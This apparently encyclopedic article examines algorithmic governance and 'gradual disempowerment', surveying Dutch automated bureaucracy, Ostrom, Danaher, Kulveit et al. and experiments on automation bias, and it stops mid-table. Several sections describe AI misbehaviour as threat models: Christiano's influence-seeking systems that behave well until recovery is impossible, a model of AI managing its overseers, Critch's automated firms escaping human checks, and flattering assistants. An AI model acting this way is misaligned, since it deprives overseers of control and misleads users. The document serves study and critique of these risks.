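# AI systems that shape human institutions, and the risk of governance without human oversight

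## What it means for an AI system to shape or govern an institution

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer systems to make, apply or enforce the rules that a group of people live under. Public agencies have practised it since at least the 1960s, when some began to process grants by computer, and companies practise it when software screens job applicants or sets credit limits. Early systems followed instructions that people had written out in full. Many newer ones derive their own criteria from data, and some can also write to claimants, move money and deal with other software. Critics worry that many such systems, each adopted for sensible reasons, could together steer collective decisions in ways that no one designed or can correct.

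### Agents, institutions and the people who answer for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, recall that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined intelligent agents thirty years ago as having autonomy, reactivity (responding to changes), pro-activeness (taking steps toward a goal unprompted) and social ability (dealing with other agents or with people). Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, describe the recent change as a move from advising to acting. For example, an agent can book a flight, while a travel chatbot only answers questions about flights. Calling software an agent in this sense does not imply that it has a mind or interests.

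The usual starting point for defining "institution" is the economist Douglass North's *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), which defines institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. These include formal constraints, such as laws and constitutions, informal ones, such as conventions and norms of behaviour, and the way people enforce both. North separates institutions, the rules of the game, from organisations, the players. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech and in most writing about AI, to mean a lasting set of formal rules and informal norms that organises how people act together. In this sense, a court, a ministry or a market is an institution.

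*Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) defines governance as the processes by which a group makes, carries out, interprets and reforms its collective decisions. In shorthand, governance determines "who can do what to whom, and on whose authority". Companies, professional bodies and community groups take part in it, as well as governments. AI-mediated governance is governance in which AI output determines much of the result.

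Accountability means that a decision-maker must explain a decision to others, who can question it and impose consequences. Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and stop or reverse it in time. Either can exist without the other. A technician who can halt a payment run has some oversight of it but may answer to nobody outside the office, while a minister may have to answer to parliament for software that nobody in the ministry can explain. Mukherjee and Chang use two terms for such failures. A "responsibility gap" occurs when a system makes decisions that even its manufacturer cannot reliably predict, so that nobody is clearly liable. A "moral crumple zone" occurs when a person is blamed for an event they were close to but had little control over. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, concludes that accountability must rest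 on the identifiable people or organisations that operate an agent, because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure the agent.

The term "societal agent" has no settled definition. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) has the closest concept, proposing to treat some AI systems as a fourth societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. A workable definition is an automated system whose actions change how people and institutions make decisions, beyond finishing a task for one user. An assistant that books a hotel for one traveller would not meet this definition unless hotels across a city began to write their cancellation rules to suit it.

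### Four roles in a benefits office

An office that pays housing benefit could use an AI system in four ways when a claimant's earnings vary from month to month. The system could inform an official by collecting and summarizing payslips and bank records, leaving the official to weigh the case. It could recommend a decision, so that the official opens the file and finds "refuse" already filled in, with a button to confirm. It could make the decision and send the letter, in which case a person looks at the claim only if the claimant objects. Or it could set a rule for later decisions. For example, the rule might treat three months of uneven income as a sign of undeclared work and send every later claim with that pattern to the fraud team.

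Errors are easier to catch when an AI system summarizes papers for an official than when it writes a rule that an office applies. The official can check the summary against the original papers. But every decision made under a wrong rule looks correct by the office's own standard, so only someone who questions the rule itself will find the error.

These labels describe the formal arrangement, but practice can drift from it. An official who confirms every recommendation has in effect left the decision to the system. Even a system that only informs has some influence on the decision, because it selects what the official sees.

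### From front-line officials to system designers

Some public agencies moved from using computers for information to using them to make decisions well before modern AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch agency that awards student grants. Officials there once had wide discretion to judge each case. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had called such officials "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their daily choices amount to public policy.

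The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and officials, who were still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law specified the assessment in such detail that staff mostly typed in forms and the computer made the decision. A person assessed an application only after a formal objection. After a reorganisation around 1996, staff began to type in less data because applicants entered their own and the system took income figures from the tax authorities. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles individual cases unless a citizen complains.

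Discretion had moved to the people who built the software. Designers, legal staff and IT specialists chose the definitions, gave vague terms exact meanings and decided which databases to link, and their choices applied to every student at once. An administrative court later rejected the way they had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. Bovens and Zouridis treat this as a problem of political control. Superiors and courts had learned to check clerks who applied rules to cases, but the designers were in effect writing the rules, and it was unclear who they answered to.

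The change also brought gains. A program is not influenced by whether someone came by car, and research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But the change also removed some flexibility. A Dutch driver caught speeding could once get a lower fine by proving that a traffic sign was absent, but the law no longer allowed this after the state automated traffic fines in 1990. The literature review *Digital Discretion* similarly suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones. Both Dutch cases involve huge numbers of routine decisions under legal rules with an if-then structure, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow the same pattern.

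### Rules, and rules about rules

The Dutch designers had so much influence because they worked one level above the individual case. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) distinguished three levels of rules in *Governing the Commons*, a book about how people manage shared resources such as irrigation water and pasture. Operational rules govern daily action, such as which farmer may draw water, when, and who checks. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that rule-making and by what procedure, for instance whether an irrigation association's council has five members or nine.

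Informing, recommending and deciding in the benefits office all belong to the operational level, because the official or the software applies existing criteria. A system that sets the rule works at the collective-choice level, as the Dutch designers did. None of these four roles is constitutional in itself, but a system would reach the constitutional level if its output determined who may amend the criteria or who sits on the body that hears appeals.

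Ostrom observed that deeper rules are usually harder and more costly to change. Influence over them is therefore likely to outlast influence over a single case. She also observed that people with no authority over their own rules are stuck in a "single-tier world", where they can only choose the best move within limits others have set. Benefit claimants have always been in roughly that position, and officials join them once they can no longer alter or suspend the criteria the software applies.

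An AI system can also change an institution without formal power over its rules. Ostrom focuses on working rules, the ones that people use, monitor and enforce in practice, which may differ from the law. Suppose the office's software only recommends, but an official who overrules it must spend an hour filling in forms. Officials soon stop overruling it, so under the working rule the software decides, even though the statute still gives the decision to the official.

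### Algorithms as institutions

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that algorithms are themselves institutions because they provide rules for how people interact, shape how people make sense of a situation, and influence who gets what. The software behind an online claim form does all three. Its fields define what counts as a household, its queue determines who waits, and claimants learn to describe their lives in terms it accepts.

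North could treat the rules of the game and the players as separate, but an AI agent can be both, because it also acts. Suppose the benefits office deploys an agent to manage claims. It determines which documents make a file complete, asks claimants for them, and closes the files of people who do not reply in time. Claimants are then dealing with an agent that also set the rules of the exchange. Almeida and colleagues call such conditions asymmetrical and warn that feedback can entrench them. In the benefits office, a closed file would leave no evidence that the claim was valid, so the agent's criteria would continue to look sound. Almeida and colleagues describe this as a structural change that people brought about through their own sustained efforts to speed up decisions, and they deny that their account treats software as a person.

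One objection to this conceptual argument is that a paper form also defines what counts as a household, yet few people would call the form an institution rather than part of one. The best reply is probably that software enforces its own categories, immediately and in every case, and that an AI agent may revise them as it works. Ostrom's definition raises a different difficulty, because she reserves the word "rule" for prescriptions that most of the people affected know about and expect others to enforce. A scoring formula that claimants have never heard of does not meet that definition. It constrains them as firmly as a rule would, but they cannot deliberately obey it or campaign to change it.

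### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) examines "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. The sociologist A. Aneesh had used the word for systems in which algorithms structure what people do, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Danaher intends the word to be neutral, and does not mean that computers seize power for their own ends. He distinguishes the hiddenness of such systems, meaning the covert collection of personal data, from their opacity, meaning that people cannot follow their reasoning. Privacy law already addresses hiddenness, but Danaher thinks opacity threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, that is, their rightful authority over the people they bind.

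His argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Suppose that some outcomes are better than others, however people arrive at them, and that a procedure is more legitimate the more reliably it reaches the better ones. Suppose also that one group is better than the rest at identifying those outcomes. It seems to follow that this group should hold most of the authority. If algorithms take the group's place, the same reasoning supports handing decisions to them. People then lose the chance to take part in public decisions or to understand them.

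Whether that loss matters depends on what makes a decision legitimate. Someone who judges procedures only by their results won't object if the results are good. Danaher thinks that results and procedure both count, since judging by results alone could justify treating witnesses cruelly if it produced more accurate verdicts. He ends somewhat pessimistic, because resisting algocracy would mean giving up real benefits and he finds no satisfactory way to accommodate it.

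Danaher also shows why a human presence may not amount to oversight. In tax enforcement, a system with a human "in the loop" selects people to audit only when an official asks. With a human "on the loop", it works continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials choose whether to carry out. With humans "out of the loop", it does everything. But if the system relies on factors too complex to put into words, an official in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess it. It also matters whether tax officials specify the patterns that an algorithm searches for or let it find its own. In the second case, the algorithm has begun to set the rule for who gets audited, even though it appears only to pick cases.

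### Three conditions for governance without human oversight

The outcome that critics fear combines three conditions:

- AI output settles what institutions do.
- The resulting pattern arises from interaction that nobody designed.
- No human body, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator, can see the pattern, contest it and reverse it.

Any one of these can occur without the others. The Dutch grants computer determined what its agency did, but people had designed it and written its rules, and a court could reject part of it. It would hardly count as AI today. Order that nobody designed, known as self-organisation, is common in human life and often useful. Törnberg notes that institutions emerge through interaction as well as by design. Long before they had computers, officials were making decisions that nobody could effectively challenge.

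The conditions could combine if the benefits office used software to flag irregular earnings, landlords used software to screen tenants, and banks used software to set credit limits. The landlords' system would treat a benefit flag as a sign of risk, the banks' system would treat a refused tenancy the same way, and the benefits software would issue a new flag when a person's credit was cut. People with uneven earnings would then fare worse with all three, although nobody at the office, the banks or the letting agencies chose that result. An appeals panel could remove the office's flag, but no body would have both the data and the authority to examine the whole loop.

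Such systems would not need a common plan or even common rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) does not count a network of independent agents as a society unless shared rules bind them and some mechanism resolves their disputes. By that standard the three systems are not a society, which is part of the problem, because a person harmed by their interaction has no forum for a complaint.

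All three conditions are matters of degree. An auditor may see a pattern but be unable to reverse it, while a court that could reverse it may learn of it only through the few claimants who sue. A ruling that takes five years also comes too late for a family that has lost its home. The conditions could develop slowly, without any one decision that people would recognise as a transfer of power. This is the concern behind "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the human participation those institutions depended on.

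## How institutions could slip from human control: the arguments

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this concern and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they ask why economies, cultures and states have been even roughly aligned so far. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people is a less visible and more important influence. Economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought to function, and nobody has seen how they behave without it.

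### The argument in five steps

In condensed form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI can replace that participation.
3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace it.
4. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they become less able to correct the other two.
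5. People could therefore lose influence over their institutions for good, even if no AI system seeks power.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise with basic economic facts. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police may refuse to attack the communities they come from. Harmful culture has been limited too, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them.

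Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, are the closest real case of a state that can do without its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rentier governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to governments that would live on taxes from AI capital. It also describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf states, so the comparison supports a point about political voice better than one about poverty.

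Even then, it doesn't show that states always neglect people they can do without. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies protect them well because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in a system that still depends on workers, many of whom expect to retire one day. Nobody can test that answer yet, since no state has ever functioned without workers.

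### Whether AI can replace people's work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. With a calculator, for example, a person still has to know which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz to argue that AI could eventually make that decision too, leaving people with no better work to move into. A company can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while training a person takes years.

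Automation may not lower wages at first. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents an economic model of the European Union, fitted to tax and national accounts data from 2023. The baseline version assumes that investors supply as much capital as companies want without demanding a higher return. In that version, automation raises wages but reduces workers' share of total income, so workers become richer while the economy depends on them less.

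Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a scenario in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute their argument, which also makes the premise hard to test in advance.

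People could also keep economic power by owning capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes with one of the most detailed critiques, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half. On this view, automation would concentrate wealth among a few people, but humans would still own it.

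Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample, from the writer Beren Millidge, to the idea that owning property guarantees a group's power when the economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example doesn't show that humans as a whole could lose power.

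### Why competition might speed this up

A company that has staff check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions when they hire people, but few similar costs when they use AI. Workers and companies also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more attractive before it can do the job.

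*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes much the same argument. Managers hand decisions to AI because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage, and once AI-run operations set the pace, other companies need AI to keep up. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar spiral in government. Officials come to see human deliberation as a damaging delay, so they delegate more, and then lose the skills they would need to question the results.

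This premise is more convincing for some institutions than for others. A trading firm that waits for human approval may lose the trade within seconds. A housing benefit office has no rival that could take its claimants. The pressure on it to automate comes from its budget, and a parliament could choose to pay for slower decisions.

International competition is harder to escape. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a more optimistic view, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders would not want to lose power by competing, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

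### Whether institutions can correct one another

People often rely on one institution to restrain another, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

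Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the claim that these feedback loops only ever make things worse, because people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, because their laws and institutions differ so much. On this view, a single worldwide loss of human control is less likely than a set of paths that branch and sometimes reverse.

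This is a good objection to any story in which people watch passively, but a weaker reason to expect that they would win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička worries that the conflict itself could be very destructive, possibly before AI is advanced enough to run much.

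### Why the loss might be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people can no longer shape important goals, challenge decisions or revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain that ability. The paper scores human influence from 0 to 1 and treats the probability of permanent loss separately, so a society could have a low score for a time and still recover.

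The four premises support a loss of human influence better than they support a permanent loss. The best argument for permanence comes from history. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even extremely cruel past regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state with automated tax revenue, administration and police might survive failing to meet those needs.

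The risk also depends on whether people would notice the loss of control in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people years to understand the problem, and powerful AI to help them solve it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns instead that each loss of control could be too small to detect until people had already given up their authority. It adds that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without one, people would probably struggle to agree on when to act.

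### Christiano on goals that people can measure

Several of these ideas appeared earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the first half of the essay, he argues that trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter to support a candidate, but badly for helping that voter find out whether the candidate would create the kind of society the voter wants. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing measurable goals, so Christiano expects institutions to get better at hitting targets without improving as much at achieving what the targets stand for.

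A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first, this could mean better policing. Later, the most effective way to meet those targets could be to hide failures and discourage complaints. Officials would notice some of this and change the targets. But as the system became more complex, they would need AI to design the corrections too, and they would judge that AI by another target. Christiano doubts that there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

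The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that act to increase their own influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and these systems would perform well because good results lead people to give them more responsibility. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. If they became common, they might behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack made recovery impossible, and then many could fail at once. People could also lose control without noticing until, for example, military leaders issued an order and nothing happened.

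Christiano describes what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the broader claim that people could lose influence even if each system followed its instructions. Better methods for controlling individual systems would therefore do more to address Christiano's concern than theirs.

### Critch's chain of automated companies

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives the clearest picture of self-organisation with no one in charge. It is a story about the future, not supported by data, but it lays out each step.

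The story begins with competing software firms that sell "management assistants". These programs analyse a company's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that use it heavily outperform their competitors, so businesses in nearly every industry adopt it, and some replace their chief executives with it.

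The most automated companies can make more deals, faster. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company then develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. The group, which Critch calls a "production web", can now maintain, expand and improve itself without input from other companies. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

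Outside checks weaken as the companies speed up. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records that would show what the companies are doing. Competition law offers little help, because it targets harm to consumers and the companies' goods are cheap and plentiful. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

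Critch then changes the details to show that they matter little. In a second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, some banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or fall behind. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

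All three versions end the same way because the same competitive pressure is present in all of them. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Reforming a single company would therefore achieve little, and Critch recommends working on the pressure itself as well as on individual AI systems.

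The last part of the story is the least convincing. People still own these companies at the start, and they need food, so it is unclear why software that followed its owners' wishes would keep producing until the farmland was gone. Perhaps each board, afraid of faster rivals, tells its software to stop pausing for approval, and thousands of quick decisions could then lead to an outcome that no board would have chosen. But the story then depends on the boards failing to agree to slow down, even though every board would be better off with such an agreement and would have very capable AI to help negotiate it.

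### Self-government by people and machines

Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) describe a similar future in *Self-governing systems* but are somewhat more hopeful. They expect AI to take on more advisory, supervisory and administrative work, often with no outside authority in charge, and ask what rules would let a group of people and software govern itself well.

One example is a shared office in which software learns how people like the heating and lighting and proposes changes, which the workers accept, modify or reject. Conflict is likely even there, because an AI agent whose goal is to save energy might turn off the heating and lights, and workers who want to be warm and see their desks might turn them back on. The group needs a way to settle such disputes and to change its rules when they stop working.

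Pitt and colleagues list eight features that the rules of a lasting group should have. The rules should determine who may join and what members owe one another, how they share knowledge and make decisions, and how they change the rules themselves. They should provide for monitoring, fair discipline and appeals, protect certain rights, and settle how the group deals with outside authorities. People's consent to the rules must be informed, meaningful and revocable, so that anyone can leave.

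The hope rests partly on Ostrom's studies of shared resources, which found that some communities kept their institutions going long after the people who wrote the first rules had died. Pitt and colleagues have not tested their list on groups that include AI. They cite the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the tendency of organisations to fall under the control of a few insiders, and warn that people may defer to software they think is cleverer than they are. They also hold that human values should take priority as long as AI systems are not persons.

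Under their proposal, people in a self-governing group would have influence because the rules gave them a say, rather than because the institution needed them, which is how Kulveit and colleagues explain human influence so far. This could work well in an office or a housing cooperative, but it is harder to apply to a tax authority, which nobody can simply leave. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that avoiding AI will become difficult in ordinary life, much as it is now difficult to deal with a court without a lawyer. A group that stops to deliberate may also lose out to one that doesn't, and the eight features offer no direct remedy for this.

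### Votes, laws and off-switches

Many people find the whole argument implausible because humans would keep the formal power to elect governments, pass laws and switch machines off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this objection by questioning how the heads of leading states and AI companies could lose control of systems that do what they are told. It presents extreme concentration of power among a small group of people as a much more likely outcome.

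The usual reply is that formal power is worth little if nobody can use it. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. An off-switch can be similarly hard to use. If the benefits office from the previous section had dismissed its trained staff, switching off the software would stop every claimant's rent money, so the minister would almost certainly not do it, despite having the authority. This reply is strong only for institutions that have kept no other way of working.

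*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. It models people's ability to override an AI system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goal. Even a system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could have a reason to manage the people who oversee it, because that goal penalizes this only slightly. This problem would arise within a single system, even without competition between companies or states.

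### AI advisers that warn their users

If AI systems were honest and loyal, they could tell people they were losing influence and suggest what to do about it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this one of the main reasons to doubt that everyone could lose power. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI were well aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

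The same essay also makes the strongest case it can against its own position. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for customers. Many customers prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell one. Some people still choose truthful assistants, but others take their warnings as an insult. Warnings also do not solve the coordination problem. An honest adviser might tell a company director that the whole industry is heading for trouble, but that slowing down alone would bankrupt the firm.

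People could lose control even without flattery. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who receives messages from an AI adviser. It defines disempowerment at a given time as:

disempowerment = value the person could have achieved alone − expected value with the adviser

The person's original goals determine both values. A helpful adviser lowers the total. But under the model's assumptions, the more influence the adviser has, the less the person can guarantee through their own choices, even though their goals have not changed. The person may be doing well and still be unable to manage if the advice becomes bad.

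Following advice is not harmful in itself, and people have long relied on doctors and accountants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts reliance on AI as disempowering only in certain cases, such as when it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not their own. It then extends the argument to institutions, where teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone if they are more efficient, even when their work reflects human values less well.

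Even a handover to good AI would raise Danaher's question of whether good results are enough to make a decision legitimate.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will arrive over decades, because new abilities matter only after someone has built them into products and organisations have changed how they work. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. They mainly compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to keep AI under control because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. Much human work would then consist of supervising AI.

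This objection is strong against forecasts of sudden change, which Kulveit and colleagues do not make. The Dutch student grants agency automated its decisions over decades, and the slow pace did not keep officials involved in making them. It did give courts and citizens time to respond, though they may not use such time well.

The point about business incentives challenges the argument more directly, because it suggests that competition could reward companies for keeping humans in control. It probably holds where a company pays for its own mistakes, as an airline does after a crash, but it is less reliable where the losses fall on other people. For example, when a benefits office wrongly refuses claims, it saves money in the short run and the claimants lose money they were owed.

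### What each theory predicts

These theories lead to different expectations, and some of them are possible to check.

| Theory | What people should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Workers' share of income falls, AI makes more major corporate decisions, and governments respond less to voters | Governments that rely less on taxes from work remain just as responsive |
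| Christiano | Official targets improve while independent measures of the same thing do not | Targets and independent measures continue to improve together |
| Critch | Automated companies trade more with one another, and countries with strict rules loosen them to keep business | Strict countries keep both their rules and their industry |
| Pitt and colleagues | Mixed groups whose members can change the rules and leave last longer and resist control by insiders | Such groups fall under the control of a few members or their software as often as others do |
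| Jedlička | Organised resistance changes how countries use AI, and their paths diverge | Countries automate in much the same way despite protests |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | High-stakes institutions adopt AI slowly, and more people work in supervising it | Courts and ministries quickly hand over decisions and cut the staff who check them |

A fall in workers' share of income is relatively easy to measure, but it would not by itself show gradual disempowerment, because it could also happen in a future in which people own the machines, tax the profits and govern themselves much as before. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose less familiar measures, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how complex new laws are, and how far elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do. The last is probably the most informative and the hardest to measure.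 A researcher would have to find cases in which voters clearly wanted a change that the automated part of a government resisted, and then check whether the change happened.

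## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

One fear is that people could keep formal power over institutions but stop using it. Whether this happens depends partly on how they treat advice from machines, which researchers can test for single decisions by varying the advice at random and comparing what people choose. The advice in older experiments was usually a score or a prediction, but in newer ones it often comes from chatbots and AI agents, which give arguments for their recommendations and may also do much of the work.

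### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a study of Dutch police officers, cites earlier research that found this bias in aviation and health care. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes how 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software, perhaps because they looked less closely at areas it had not marked.

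In cancer screening there is a right answer, so researchers can tell when someone relies on software too much or too little. Many official decisions have no single right answer. Two competent officials could read the same housing benefit file and disagree about whether the evidence is good enough without either making a mistake. Experiments on officials have handled this problem in different ways.

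### Officials who follow advice selectively

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to look for automation bias in public decisions. They also looked for what a VU Amsterdam summary calls selective adherence, in which decision-makers follow an algorithm's advice when it confirms what they already believe. For example, an official prejudiced against a group might accept a negative prediction about its members but question the same prediction about anyone else.

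In the first experiment, members of the public saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. However, this comparison can only detect extra deference to machines, so it would miss a case in which people trusted both sources too much.

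The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This casts doubt on the idea that human review makes automated advice fairer. Even if an algorithm made as many mistakes about one group as another, officials who corrected fewer of its mistakes about minorities would produce discriminatory decisions.

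The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants were members of the public, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between the two groups.

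In the police study, *‘Just like I thought’*, officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which recommends where or how to direct police work. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Officers with good intuitions could therefore catch some of the system's errors, but officers with bad ones would probably reject the advice they most needed.

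### Risk scores for judges

Field trials can show whether people behave the same way when their decisions have real consequences. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In some cases but not others, the judge received a score estimating the risk that an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

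This result is evidence against the idea that officials automatically follow a score. The judge may still have often independently reached the conclusion the score pointed to, because the score used facts the judge could already see, such as a person's age and criminal record. A judge also has more reasons to resist advice than someone who is new to a subject and works alone with an AI agent, because a judge has long experience of similar cases, hears from both sides and signs the order.

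### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this second situation in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. They studied decisions where the evidence supported more than one answer. Their shorter account for Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the assumption they wanted to check. People tend to assume that when experts hand work to an agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the experts still make the decisions that matter.

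Fifty professional analysts took part in the trial, each working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, all of them had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. About 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and would consider it worthwhile if it raised farm productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices before estimating the gain, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each:

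| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
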